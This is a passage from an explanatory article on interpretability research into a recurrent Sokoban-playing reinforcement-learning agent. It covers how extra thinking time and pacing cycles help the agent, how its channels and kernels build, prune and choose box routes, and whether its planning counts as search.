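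The slow growth may also explain why the benefit levels off. Six thinking steps add 18 ticks, which should be enough to complete most routes on an 8×8 playing area.

The plan keeps growing after the agent starts to move. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new Sokoban agents that make a single pass through their layers at each move. They compared a two-layer agent with a four-layer one, using probes to predict each agent's future moves. They set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted moves were correct, then measured the share of actual future moves the probes found. The four-layer agent's plan was more complete at first, but the two-layer agent's plan caught up over the next few moves, and the two agents performed almost equally well.

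Agents that could not carry their hidden state from one move to the next needed more layers than recurrent agents and still did worse. With the smallest computing budget, their performance stopped improving at eight layers, while that of the recurrent agents stopped improving at four. A recurrent network can thus spread its planning over several moves, as long as it does not make the level unsolvable in the meantime. Anokhin and colleagues suggested that easy stretches, such as a walk down a corridor, give an agent time to refine its plan for a harder decision.

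### Boxes placed too soon

An unfinished plan does the most harm when the agent acts on it immediately. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target, and looked separately at the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any. In those levels, thinking delayed the first three boxes, but averaged over all medium levels, it brought every box to its target sooner. Thinking therefore delays the agent's early progress in the levels where starting quickly was the mistake, rather than slowing it in general.

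In the same comparison, the fourth box arrives sooner with thinking time in the rescued levels, but this is weak evidence. Without thinking time, the agent fails these levels, so it never has all four boxes on targets at once. The averages leave out boxes that never arrive, so the fourth-box average without thinking time includes only unusual games, such as those in which the agent moved an earlier box back off its target.

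In one level that the agent solves only when given time to think, the boxes are labelled A to D and their targets a to d. Without thinking time, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. It then goes back and pushes A onto a, but by then B can no longer reach b. The agent still delivers C and D, then stays roughly in place for the rest of the game. After six thinking steps, it pushes A onto a first and solves the level.

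On another level, thinking makes the agent's solution longer. Without thinking steps, the agent pushes C part of the way, delivers A and B, and finishes with C and D on its way back down. After six thinking steps, it delivers B first, then walks back for A before moving on to C and D. It solves the level both times and sends the boxes to the same targets, but the detour adds steps. A map of box routes doesn't specify the order in which to deliver the boxes, so the network may improve the routes during the wait without improving the order. The researchers chose these levels from the first ten examples of each kind, so the levels show what can happen but not how often.

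Very long waits can turn a success into a failure. In one level from a separate collection, the agent succeeds with 0 to 16 thinking steps and fails with 32 or more, probably because training did not prepare it for such waits. FAR.AI's agent could keep the board unchanged only by walking into something that would not move, so it probably seldom saw the same board many times in a row. Bush and colleagues found something similar when they tested their network on levels without a player, where the board never changes. The network formed a plan, but in some of these levels it lost the plan many steps later.

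The reward may explain why training did not produce an agent that always thinks first, even if thinking helps on balance. During training, the agent could gain time only by moving, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points, so six steps of thought would lose 0.6 points in every level. The finished agent solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels. Even if thinking let it solve all the others, and each extra solution were worth 20 points, the gain would average only 0.14 points per level. Thinking every time would therefore lose reward unless it also shortened the average solution by almost five steps, so the agent does better by thinking only in the levels that require it.

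### Walking in circles

In one medium level, the agent without thinking time walks down, up, down, up and down before it pushes a box, and then solves the level. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. The walking moves no boxes, but each step gives the network three more ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues called this pacing and compared it to a person "buying time".

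The team measured pacing by counting cycles, which are stretches of play that return the player and every box to the squares they occupied earlier. The shortest cycle, one step away and one step back, lowers the score by 0.2 points and adds six ticks. The agent cannot ruin a level during a cycle, because a cycle can only include pushes that the agent can undo.

On the medium validation levels, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found 13,702 cycles, excluding those that only revisited another cycle's states. Most began within the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. If the agent paces to gain computation, it should pace less when it gets that computation another way. The researchers tested this at the start of the game and in the middle of it.

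- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the cycles that began in the first five steps.
- The researchers also replaced each cycle, wherever it occurred, with the same number of thinking steps. If the cycle had lasted N steps, no new cycle began during the next N steps in 82.39% of cases.
- After such a replacement, the game went through exactly the same states as it had after the real cycle, for at least 30 steps, in at least 60% of levels.

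The matching states are the most informative result. Almost any disturbance might break a cycle, since one different move is enough, but a random disturbance would be less likely to leave the agent on the same course for 30 moves. Some of the agreement must come from levels that allow only one sensible continuation. Still, in most levels the agent played the same way after waiting as it did after walking, so the walking itself seems to have contributed little besides time.

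The agent also tends to move in cycles when its plan is poor. On hard levels, the F1 of the probe for box directions was 51% at the start of cycles, compared with 68% elsewhere. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside them. On medium levels, it improved by 1.40 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 equally far into games that had no cycle at that point.

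The plan apparently improves at its usual rate while the agent paces, and the advantage of pacing is that the agent doesn't commit to anything in the meantime. A poor plan has more room to improve, which would explain the larger gain in F1 during cycles. The F1 was 49 points short of a perfect score at the start of cycles and 32 points short elsewhere, and the improvement per step was about 2% of that shortfall in both cases.

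In the most direct test, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues let the agent wait at a lower penalty by retraining the network for 800 million steps with an extra action that does nothing. They tried penalties between 0.05 and 0.1 points for this action. The retrained agents waited instead of moving in cycles. They solved between 60% and 70% of levels, so the lower penalty for waiting did not make them notably stronger. But the switch is evidence against the idea that the agent moves in cycles because it is lost or because the movement itself is useful.

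### Which cycles may be accidental

About a quarter of the early cycles remained after six thinking steps, and in almost 18% of the replacements the agent soon began a new cycle. The network may have needed more time in these cases, or the cycles may have had nothing to do with planning. In the same test on a DRC(1,1), a smaller network that plans less far ahead, thinking steps removed only about 60% of the early cycles. The researchers concluded that the weaker agent goes in circles by accident more often.

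Some repetition is clearly useless. In one medium training level, the agent tries to put two boxes onto the same target. It pushes one on, takes it off, puts the other in its place, and repeats this indefinitely. A choice between equal options can also cause a detour, as in the hand-made level with two equally good paths to the box.

Even the useful cycles may not be deliberate. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that the network is "deliberately using more computation by pacing", but it seems to have no clear record of whether it is pacing. When they trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle, its F1 reached only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle.

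The same evidence fits a simpler account, in which the network does not have to detect that it needs more time. The agent may drift back and forth while no route is strong enough to determine the next push, and training may have preserved this habit because solving a level late brings far more reward than failing it. The retraining result fits too, since training would favour a way of not committing that loses less reward. The extra computation would still be the reason the habit increases reward.

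### When the benefit appears in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time throughout training as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. The benefit rose quickly and was already strong after 70 million steps, 3.5% of the way through training. It then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones.

Part of the decline on medium levels probably occurs because the agent has fewer failures left for extra thinking time to fix. It failed 52% of these levels after 100 million training steps, but only 23% at the end of training. The researchers speculated that the agent may also learn better rules of thumb, so that it needs less thought, and that it may learn when to pace to gain thinking time, so that the added steps only duplicate time it would have taken anyway.

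Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes on each copy. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved when they kept it still for the first five steps. The number of extra levels solved was strongly correlated with how well the probes could read the agent's plans, and the agent benefited reliably from the wait only once the probes could read them well. It also became able to refine its plans during the wait at about the same stage of training.

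This timing is expected if the benefit depends on the plans, but it is modest evidence for that because many abilities improve together early in training. The probes also predict the agent's own later moves, which is harder while it plays erratically, so their scores may rise partly because the agent becomes more consistent. The tick-by-tick measurements avoid this problem because they follow a trained network whose weights stay fixed while its plan improves.

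## How does the network store, build and revise a plan?

The network has separate channels for each direction of movement. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box will probably move right from there later in the game. Routes begin as short stretches of activity near boxes and targets, and the network's weights lengthen these stretches until they meet. A stretch that runs into a wall shrinks back, and where two directions are both active at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found this in 2025 by reading the weights of FAR.AI's agent, and they checked many of the steps with interventions.

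### Path channels

The team described what each of the network's 96 channels seemed to mark during play and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What strong activity at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
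| Grid next action | 4 | The agent is about to move from here in the channel's direction |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move is in the channel's direction (active on the whole board) |
| Entity | 8 | A target, and in some channels a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the team could identify |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels, and the remaining groups contain 37. "Strong" means far from zero, because some channels use negative numbers. For example, one of the "box down" channels in layer 2 is negative wherever the plan contains a downward push.

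Most channels are also spatially offset. Of the 20 box channels, 16 store information about a square at a position one square away from it, in some cases diagonally. This doesn't harm the network, because the kernels that read a channel can correct for the offset, but it makes the channel harder for researchers to read or edit correctly.

The labels began as informal descriptions, so the team checked them with linear regression. For each channel, they found the weighted sum of 17 facts about a square that best matched the channel's activity at that square. Five facts described the current board, such as whether the square held a box. The other twelve described future box moves, future agent moves and the agent's next action, each in four directions. The table gives the average correlation, in per cent, between the best weighted sum and the actual activity. The agent row includes the next-action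 channels.

| Group | Board and future moves | Board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 66.4 | 20.8 |
| Agent movement | 50.8 | 13.3 |
| Combined | 48.0 | 23.4 |
| Entity | 76.7 | 70.7 |
| Unlabelled | 40.2 | 15.5 |

Entity channels mostly repeat what is on the board, while the activity of path channels is hard to explain without the future moves. The fit is loose, however, since a correlation of 50% accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a channel's activity. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because yes-or-no facts cannot capture a plan that strengthens gradually or a route the network considers and then drops.

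The regression fits the unlabelled channels much better when it includes future moves, so they probably hold some of the plan too. The grouping is also imprecise for the combined channels, since one of the 29 mainly marks targets.

### Two pushes from one square

Bush and colleagues looked for a "box push direction" that covers only the next push from each square. A full plan may need more than one push per square, because one box can leave a square to the right and another can later leave it downwards.

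The network stores its plan in short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly steps 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box channels and one of the 10 agent channels are long-term.

To trace how a planned push passes from a long-term channel to a short-term one, the team averaged each channel's contribution at squares where a box went right and a box later went down. Until the rightward push happens, a long-term "down" channel in layer 1 stores the later push and keeps sending it to a short-term "down" channel in layer 2, but a short-term "right" channel blocks the transfer by closing one of the receiving channel's gates. Once the box has gone right, the "right" channel becomes inactive at that square, the gate opens, and the downward push enters the short-term channel.

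### What happens when researchers erase or edit the channels

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing the memory of the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote a chosen group with activations from a single step of computation, which removes whatever the group had built up over earlier steps. They then measured how far the solve rate fell on medium levels:

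| Channels without their memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Erasing the past state of path channels hurts performance about four times as much as erasing that of the same number of other channels. This experiment shows where the network keeps its memory, not which channels it needs. The network recomputes the next-action channels at every move, so erasing their past state has little effect on performance, even though the channels themselves may be essential.

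The team also edited channels to make the agent take a randomly chosen action. This worked in 99.7% of cases for the pooled next-action channels, 86.3% for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The 99.7% is weak evidence about planning, because the next-action channels come just before the output and editing them is almost the same as overwriting the move. The box channels are several stages further back, so the 86.3% means that a change to a box's planned route usually carries through those stages and changes the move.

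### Why single channels work better than probes

Editing single channels worked slightly better than the team's earlier probe edits for the boxes and much better for the agent, even though a probe can use every channel at once.

That advantage barely helps with prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of predicting the agent's next action: a single channel, a linear probe, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For "right", the channel's F1 was 91.7%, the probe's 92.2% and the autoencoder's 85.8%. For "left", the scores were 85.1%, 85.0% and 76.2%. Every autoencoder feature that the researchers could interpret already had its own channel. The 2025 paper lists the four channels in this comparison as the pooled next-action channels.

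The extra channels are a drawback for editing because part of each probe edit changes activations that accompany the plan but don't affect the moves.

The shifted channels probably add to the problem. The 2024 probe read every channel at the same square, and edits based on it changed every channel at that square. In a channel shifted by one square, such an edit alters the record of the neighbouring square.

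Single channels have another advantage, which mattered more for later work. Each channel has its own input and output kernels, so researchers can inspect those weights directly to see how activity in one channel produces activity in another.

### One layer in equations

Let e be the encoded board, u the output of the layer below (for the first layer, the third layer's previous output) and h′ the layer's own previous output. From these, the layer computes four gates at each tick, which are grids of numbers with one sheet per channel. Here \* stands for sliding a kernel over the grid, A, B and C are kernels, and each b is a constant:

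i = tanh( A₁\*e + B₁\*u + C₁\*h′ + b₁ )

j = σ( A₂\*e + B₂\*u + C₂\*h′ + b₂ )

f = σ( A₃\*e + B₃\*u + C₃\*h′ + b₃ )

o = tanh( A₄\*e + B₄\*u + C₄\*h′ + b₄ )

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The layer then updates its cell state c from the previous one, c′, and computes its output h, multiplying square by square:

c = f × c′ + i × j

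h = o × tanh(c)

Here, i is the new content, j sets how much of it enters, f sets how much of the old cell state remains, and o scales the result. In most LSTMs, o lies between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink the content. The DRC uses tanh for o, so o can also be negative and reverse the content's sign, which matters when a route hits a wall.

Some parts of these equations contribute little. When the team replaced f with its average value, the solve rate fell by only 2.66%. Replacing the cell state c at the first tick of every move cost 21.28%. The same treatment of i, j, o or h left the network unable to solve a single level. The researchers therefore used a simpler approximation, with a constant μ in place of the old cell state:

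h ≈ o × tanh( μ + i × j ).

In this approximation, all information the layer carries over from the previous tick enters through h′ and its kernels, which make up most of the planning mechanism. The approximation omits a part that accounts for about a fifth of the solve rate, so it describes the main mechanism but can't fully replace the network.

The encoder is easier to handle because it has no nonlinear steps. The team could therefore merge its two convolutions with the first kernel of each gate, which gives a single 9×9 kernel from the coloured picture to the gate. This kernel shows which colours, and at what distance, switch a channel on.

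### How a route starts and grows

The merged kernels start the routes. In a "box right" channel, they activate squares to the right of a box, along which the box might travel, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box could be pushed right to reach it. The "box left", "box up" and "box down" channels work the same way in their own directions. At this stage, the network has only short route fragments leading away from boxes and towards targets.

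Plan extension kernels then lengthen the fragments. The straight kernels work within a single direction, and separate kernels extend the two ends of a route.

- Forward from a box: a box that goes right from square 3 arrives on square 4 and may go right again from there. Activity at square 3 therefore adds activity at square 4.
- Backward from a target: if the plan needs a rightward push from square 4, a box must first get to square 4, and a rightward push from square 3 would bring it there. Activity at square 4 therefore adds activity at square 3.

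Turning kernels connect channels for different directions. A box that goes right from square 3 could go down from square 4, so activity in "right" at square 3 adds some activity in "down" at square 4. The same kernel also works backwards. A box that goes right from a square could have arrived there from above, so activity in "right" at that square adds activity in "down" at the square above.

These rules describe where a Sokoban box ends up after a push and how it could have reached its current position. Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model, the component of a planning program that represents what each action does. The network must have learned these rules because they helped it earn reward.

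The straight kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe routes that first grow in straight lines, then turn near walls or near squares that belong to a perpendicular direction. This would also explain why, in the earlier experiment, the network was left alone after the researchers imposed a roundabout route and replaced it with one that had fewer turns.

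The weights are less regular than the rules. The team plotted every kernel that connects one "box down" channel to another. Many show the clean pattern, but most do not. The rules seem to describe the kernels' combined effect, and a single kernel may depart from them.

Bush and colleagues had already seen routes grow this way in their own agent. They used probes to draw the plan as it formed, and saw some routes grow forward from boxes, others grow backward from targets, and several parts of the plan grow at the same time. They inferred from these pictures, without examining the weights, that the agent searches from both ends. The kernels in FAR.AI's network provide a mechanism for the same behaviour, though that network has a different input and reward from Bush and colleagues' agent.

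The network may have several channels for each direction because this speeds up planning. If each layer has its own "box right" channel, a route can advance one square per layer, or up to three per tick. On a 20×20 level, routes extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

### How a route stops

On their own, the straight kernels would extend a route too far at both ends. The forward kernel would add a push from the target square, which would move the box off the target. The backward kernel would add a push from the square behind the box, where there is no box to push. In a finished rightward route, the team observed both extensions and the negative signals that cancel them. These signals come from the encoder and from channels that mark fixed features of the level, including the entity channels. Similar signals keep routes out of walls.

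The network also has to delete pushes it has carried out. When a box or the agent moves, the encoder detects the new position and sends the path channels a signal whose sign is opposite to the plan's. This removes the latest move from the start of the route and leaves the rest of the plan in place.

### A corridor, tick by tick

The following illustration uses invented numbers and a much simpler rule than the real network. The player stands at the left end of a corridor, with a box beside it and the target at the far end:

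```
#########
#@$    .#
#########
```

Number the squares 1 to 7 from the left, so that the player is on 1, the box on 2 and the target on 7. The solution is five pushes to the right, from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A single "box right" channel starts at zero and follows this rule at every tick:

- Each square receives half the previous value of the square on its left (forward extension) and half that of the square on its right (backward extension).
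- The encoder adds 1 at the box's square and 1 at the last square before the target.
- Stop signals subtract 1 at the target and 1 at the square behind the box.
- Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1.

Suppose the agent has one thinking step, which gives it six ticks before it moves:

| Tick | 1 (player) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
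| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |

At tick 2, the fragment at each end of the route has grown by one square. The two fragments meet on square 4 at tick 3, and from then on each strengthens the other, so the values in the middle climb towards 1. A fragment that met no other would have stayed weaker, because each of its squares would get support from only one side.

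At tick 2, squares 1 and 7 each receive 0.5 from their neighbour and −1 from the stop signal, so their values stay at 0. When the player pushes the box onto square 3, square 2 becomes the square behind the box, and the stop signal there deletes the completed push from the plan.

### Backing out of a dead end

The network builds a route square by square, so the route can grow in the wrong direction. When that happens, the network removes the route with the same kernels that built it.

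At a wall, the gate o is strongly negative, so it reverses the sign of the positive content that an arriving route produces. With invented numbers, if tanh(c) is 0.6 and o is −0.9, the output at the wall is −0.54. The extension kernels pass this value on as they would a positive one. Under the corridor rule above, the square before the wall would receive −0.27. That square's activity falls, so it gives less support to the square before it, and the route shrinks from the blocked end.

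The two kinds of straight kernel let negative values travel back to where a route started. The backward kernels return them to the box if the route grew forward from a box, and the forward kernels return them to the target if it grew backward from a target.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network as it revised a plan on a 20×20 level. A route grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn. The kernel that extends a route straight ahead was stronger than the one that turns it, so the route went up, reached a wall, turned, and reached a second wall. There the "box right" channel became negative, and the negative values spread back along the route. This weakened the upward branch at the junction, and the turn there became active instead. The new branch joined the route coming from the box. About four moves passed between reaching the second wall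 and completing the route, so the agent had to avoid making the level unsolvable in the meantime.

When the researchers forced the value at the second wall to be positive, the route never shrank, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

They then looked for similar events on 512 levels, choosing cases where a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step and a neighbouring square had been negative just before. They made the neighbour's value positive and counted a success if the planned square kept its activity. This worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, where negative values also serve other purposes, such as suppressing a competing direction or avoiding pushes that would make the level unsolvable.

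The test probably overstates the effect somewhat. Replacing a negative value with a positive one removes the signal to retreat but also adds a signal to extend the route, and either change could keep the neighbouring square active. Setting the value to zero would have removed the first signal without adding the second. The evidence from the route through the wall on the 20×20 level has the same weakness, although there the researchers could also see the negative values spread backward in the unedited network.

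### Choosing one direction

At some squares, a box could go two ways, and activity begins to build up for both directions. The short-term box channels resolve this by inhibiting each other. For example, activity in the "right" channel at a square reduces activity in the "down" channel there, and vice versa. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Another small illustration with invented numbers shows how a slight lead can decide the outcome. Let "right" start at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5. At each tick, each direction becomes 1.5 times its own value minus half the other's, within the limits of 0 and 1:

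| Tick | Right | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The gap doubles at each tick until one direction is gone. The real network behaved similarly on a level built with two equally good routes, one starting down and one starting right. Both routes were about equally active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had shut off the other. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

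Long-term channels do not compete in this way. If they did, a push planned for much later would compete with the next push from the same square, and the network could not store both.

The contest also fits two earlier results. In the level with two equally good paths to the box, one edit at the first step decided which path the agent took, as expected if a small early advantage grows by itself. That contest, however, was between paths for the agent, not the box. In the other result, the edits imposed an inferior route, and their effect faded once the researchers stopped making them, because the network's own fragments could overtake that route.

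The network selects the route with the strongest activity, and a route's activity can be strong for reasons other than the route's quality. Short routes usually win because they connect first, but the researchers could make the network select a longer one.

### From a box's route to the agent's next move

A map of box routes doesn't tell the agent which key to press. The network gets from one to the other in three stages.

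First, the network copies the box routes into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down. A kernel in layer 2 therefore moves the activity in the "box down" channel up by one square and writes it into an "agent down" channel. In the corridor example, "box right" was active on squares 2 to 6, so "agent right" would be active on squares 1 to 5. Other weights in the same kernel help pick a single path when a box could go down several parallel ones.

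Second, the network fills in the path the agent walks from its position to the square it has to push from. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which lengthen paths forward and backward as the box kernels do, and their own stop signals at boxes and at the agent.

Third, it picks out the one move that comes next. This stage follows the three ticks of each move closely.

1. At the first tick, a channel in layer 3 marks the square where the agent stands.
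2. At the second tick, the grid next-action channels combine this mark with the agent's planned path. The agent-movement channels for the other directions subtract from each candidate, so only the channel for the coming move is strongly active at the agent's square.
3. At the third tick, the pool-and-inject shortcut spreads that signal everywhere. The pooled next-action channel for the chosen direction lights up across the whole grid, and the final network reads the move from it.

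The forget gate f, which hardly matters elsewhere, helps the signal build up in the second stage. The network also uses the same channel for different purposes at different ticks. The channel that marks the agent's position at the first tick is the pooled next-action channel for "left" at the third.

The network has largely chosen its current move by the second tick, so anything it adds to the plan at the third can probably help only the next move.

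The copying stage also explains why the agent's steps are harder to steer than the boxes. During a push, the agent's path comes from the box's route, and the box channels keep writing that path into the agent channels. An edit to an agent channel has to overcome this input, while an edit to a box channel also changes the agent's path. The kernels thus handle the boxes first and the agent second, as Bush and colleagues had suspected of their own network.

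### Early in training, the wiring is already there

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the winner-takes-all wiring, through which directions inhibit each other, was in place by 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the full run.

The agent still failed more than half of the medium levels after 100 million steps, so much of its improvement in play came later. The remaining training may have adjusted the strength of the weights, added rules of thumb for bad pushes, or built other parts of the planner. The early date applies only to the winner-takes-all weights and does not show when the extension kernels or the backtracking reached their final form.

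### Behaviour that remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial and list behaviour it does not cover. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels hold both routes, but the team does not know how or when the network switches between them. The third stage above covers how the network picks the next step along the agent's path, but not why the path leads to one box before another.

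Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes makes the network choose a different route, even when the change does not affect which route is best. Competition between routes could cause this by magnifying small differences, but the researchers have not traced any of these cases to particular weights.

The mechanisms described so far act on single squares and their neighbours. None of them would obviously prevent two boxes from heading for the same target, and in the medium level mentioned earlier, the agent endlessly pushes two boxes towards one target. Since such failures are rare, the network presumably has some way of dividing the targets among the boxes. It presumably also has some mechanism behind its tendency to avoid pushing boxes into hopeless positions. The team attributes this tendency to learned rules of thumb in the short-term channels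 but doesn't explain how those rules work.

Some channels are hard to interpret. One in layer 2 grows steadily more active on the outer wall as the game goes on, so it may track time. In a layer 3 channel, the activation at one square stays constant for the first half of a game and then rises steadily. The researchers could not tell whether it tracks time or expected reward.

They also tried several standard tools that might have filled such gaps, including network pruning, automated searches for important connections, and sparse autoencoders. None worked well on this network, so most of the account comes from inspecting channels and kernels by hand.

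## Is this process a search, and how does it choose between plans?

Whether this process is a search depends on how much comparison between plans the word requires. The network builds several routes at once, drops those that run into obstacles, and keeps the strongest of the rest. Researchers have found no sign that it estimates how good each complete plan is and picks the best. It usually ends up with short routes because they connect first, but in one experiment it chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one.

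### Two definitions

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network represents its plan causally if the plan passes both tests described earlier, prediction by a simple probe and steering by edits. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be incomplete, and the evaluation may use rules of thumb instead of predicting the board exactly.

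By this standard, they concluded with low confidence that DRC(3,3) has a plan but does not search. In one level, their probe first showed a route that took the fourth box down and then right, and later showed a different route, so the network had apparently considered the two one after the other. The team did not find two plans at the same time or a mechanism for comparing them. They added that most of their evidence would also fit a search with an unfamiliar heuristic.

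Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, given earlier, is less demanding. It also requires an agent to evaluate its plans, but the agent need not hold alternative plans at the same time or give each one a value. An agent that drafts one route, finds that it cannot work and replaces it would be planning under this definition but not searching under the other. This difference explains much of the disagreement, since both teams saw routes form and change.

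### Rejecting routes that cannot work

A route can look fine on a map and still be impossible, because the player needs somewhere to stand. Here is a small example:

```
######
#  @ #
#  $ #
### ##
### .#
######
```

Two pushes down and one to the right would bring the box to the target, but the last push is impossible because there is a wall to the left of the box, where the player would have to stand.

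Bush and colleagues built five levels in which the obvious route fails and a longer one works. In all five, the probe first showed the obvious route and then, some ticks or moves later, the longer one. A single learned rule could handle the example above, since a wall to the left of a square always rules out a rightward push from it. At least one of these levels requires more. There, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then right along it. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have reached the box's left side to make the second push, or got to another box and target beyond it. This cannot all be worked out from the squares next to the box, so the network probably used information from a wider area.

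The team also changed the walls mid-game. In five levels, they added a wall that blocked the planned route, and each time the network formed a new route over the next few moves. In five other levels, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route, and the network switched to it in only three.

A search that kept comparing route lengths would have switched in all five levels. Bush and colleagues suggested that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for alternatives. The mechanisms in FAR.AI's agent offer a more specific explanation, if the Cambridge agent works the same way. Adding a wall creates negative values that undo a route, but removing one does not, and the old route keeps suppressing the alternatives. The timing loosely fits this explanation, because the wall disappeared after the first or second move in the three levels where the network switched, and after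 the second or third in the other two, when the old route had had more time to settle. Five levels are too few to confirm the pattern.

Those examples show what the network can do, but not how often. A larger experiment used the trap from the Cutoff levels, where pushing a box onto the nearest target seals off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The team prepared 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and varied the agent's thinking time:

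| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each further thinking step let the agent handle about four more squares of the corridor, slightly more than one per tick. The probes showed that this was because the agent's planned path grew backward from the far end, and the network changed the first push when the path reached the target at the entrance.

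A fixed rule against pushing boxes into corridor entrances would work equally quickly at every corridor length. The results are therefore good evidence that the network takes distant consequences into account and has to compute them. They do not show that it compares complete plans, because a single plan that grows until it conflicts with the first push would produce the same pattern.

### In what sense is it bidirectional?

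Bush and colleagues describe the process as a parallel form of bidirectional search. A bidirectional search works forward from the starting point and backward from the goal until the two searches meet, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. With three options at each step and a ten-step solution, a forward search may have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches have only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total.

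The DRC gets a different kind of saving. A standard search program extends one possibility at a time, but the network updates every square at each tick, so growing a route from both ends takes about half as many ticks as growing it from one. That is still valuable in Sokoban, where an early mistake can be permanent. The game also suits the method because boxes and targets are obvious places to start. Bush and colleagues point out that a strong Sokoban program without deep learning, published by Shoham and Elidan in 2021, also plans forward and backward.

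The DRC resembles a standard Sokoban search less closely in what it extends. A standard search moves from one complete position to another, and each position specifies where the player and every box would be. The DRC extends arrows across a map, and nobody has found a sequence of complete future boards in its hidden state.

Bush and colleagues argue that the map can still serve as an implicit model of the environment, since it represents both future pushes and where the boxes will go. The kernels in FAR.AI's agent support a narrower claim, because they encode only some of the rules and depend on separate stop signals for the rest.

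### Looking for the value of a plan

To select the best of several plans, a network needs some measure of how good each one is. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a measure by training probes to predict the critic's output, which is the network's estimate of the reward still to come. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the critic's estimates that a probe's predictions account for:

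R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A probe that always predicted the average would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. The ranges below cover the different layers.

| Probe reads | R² |
|---|---|
| Every square of the board, each with its own weights | 97.7–99.7% |
| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
| One square at a time | 41.0–79.2% |

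The high scores are less informative than they look, because the critic computes its estimate from the third layer's hidden state, which must therefore contain the necessary information. The second row is more interesting, because averaging removes all information about where things are but hardly lowers the score.

Averaging a channel over the board would preserve a count of planned squares. Suppose a channel is 1 at every square of a planned route and 0 elsewhere. On a board of 100 squares, its average is 0.07 for a 7-square route and 0.13 for a 13-square route. The probe can therefore estimate how much play is left without information about where it will happen.

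The critic can predict future reward largely from the number of steps left in the level. Training discounts rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so the 10 points for finishing a level are worth 10 × 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 points from ten steps away and 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0 from thirty. The penalty for each step widens the gap. Taufeeque and colleagues thought the successful probes were probably indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on.

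If they are right, the network can compute its estimate from the plan it already has. Choosing between two plans would require a separate value for each. The researchers checked whether the one-square probes' readings corresponded to the values of different plans and found no such pattern. This is only weak evidence that no such values exist, because the probes had learned to predict one number for the whole position, and a network could store the values of single routes in a form that such probes would miss.

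### Comparing the network with A*

The same team compared the network's effort with that of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves to go. The researchers estimated the moves to go by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counting squares across and down and ignoring walls.

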